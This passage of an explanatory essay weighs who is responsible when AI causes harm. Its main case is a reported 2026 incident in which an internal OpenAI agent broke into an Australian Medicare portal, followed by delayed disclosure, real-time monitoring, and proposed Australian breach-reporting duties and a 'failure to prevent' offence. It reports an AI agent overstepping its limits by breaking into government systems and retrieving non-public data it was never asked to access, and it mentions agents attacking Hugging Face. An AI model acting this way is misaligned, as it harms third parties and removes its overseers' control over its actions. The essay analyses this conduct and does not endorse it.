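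In August 2025, a Florida jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between Tesla and a driver using its Autopilot. The driver had reached for a dropped phone, and his car killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Civil courts can split fault in this way, whereas the criminal case over the Tempe crash ended with one conviction.

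### The Medicare portal breach

Air Canada's chatbot did its assigned job badly, whereas in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, though nobody had asked it to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one health agency before breaking into the Medicare portal. It retrieved non-public data from the portal, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

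On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. He said that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he also called the breaches accidental.

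OpenAI didn't instruct its agent to break in, so it can't be accused of intending the break-in, but it can still be accused of carelessness because it chose the agent's tasks, tools and access. In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, points out that an agent's autonomy starts with what people give it in these three areas.

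It is less certain that OpenAI should have foreseen a break-in. The breach happened before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and security experts called the breach the first of its kind. But Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that sounds if they misuse the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this had let the company report another breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. If this monitoring was practical in October, OpenAI could probably have had some version of it in June.

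The delay in telling Australia is easier to judge, because people caused it. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't report it until 10 September, 29 days later, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Kwon explained that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter for technical contacts, and accepted that this wasn't good enough. The Australian side was slow too. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days.

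Australian law has so far held nobody responsible. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. But no court has tested this, and the police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that some experts disagree and think prosecutors should charge OpenAI.

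In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. It plans a safety regulator and a duty to report breaches, with a bill due in 2027. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament they would welcome such a duty and acknowledged that reporting was still voluntary. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) cautions that the recommendations themselves create no new duty.

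The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that it would apply if a company developed a model that engages in harmful conduct and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone had told the agent to break in, so the offence would move responsibility back to the people who prepared the test. To decide what counts as reasonable in a case like the June breach, a court would have to consider whether a careful developer would have monitored its agents in real time when nobody had yet publicly reported such a break-in.
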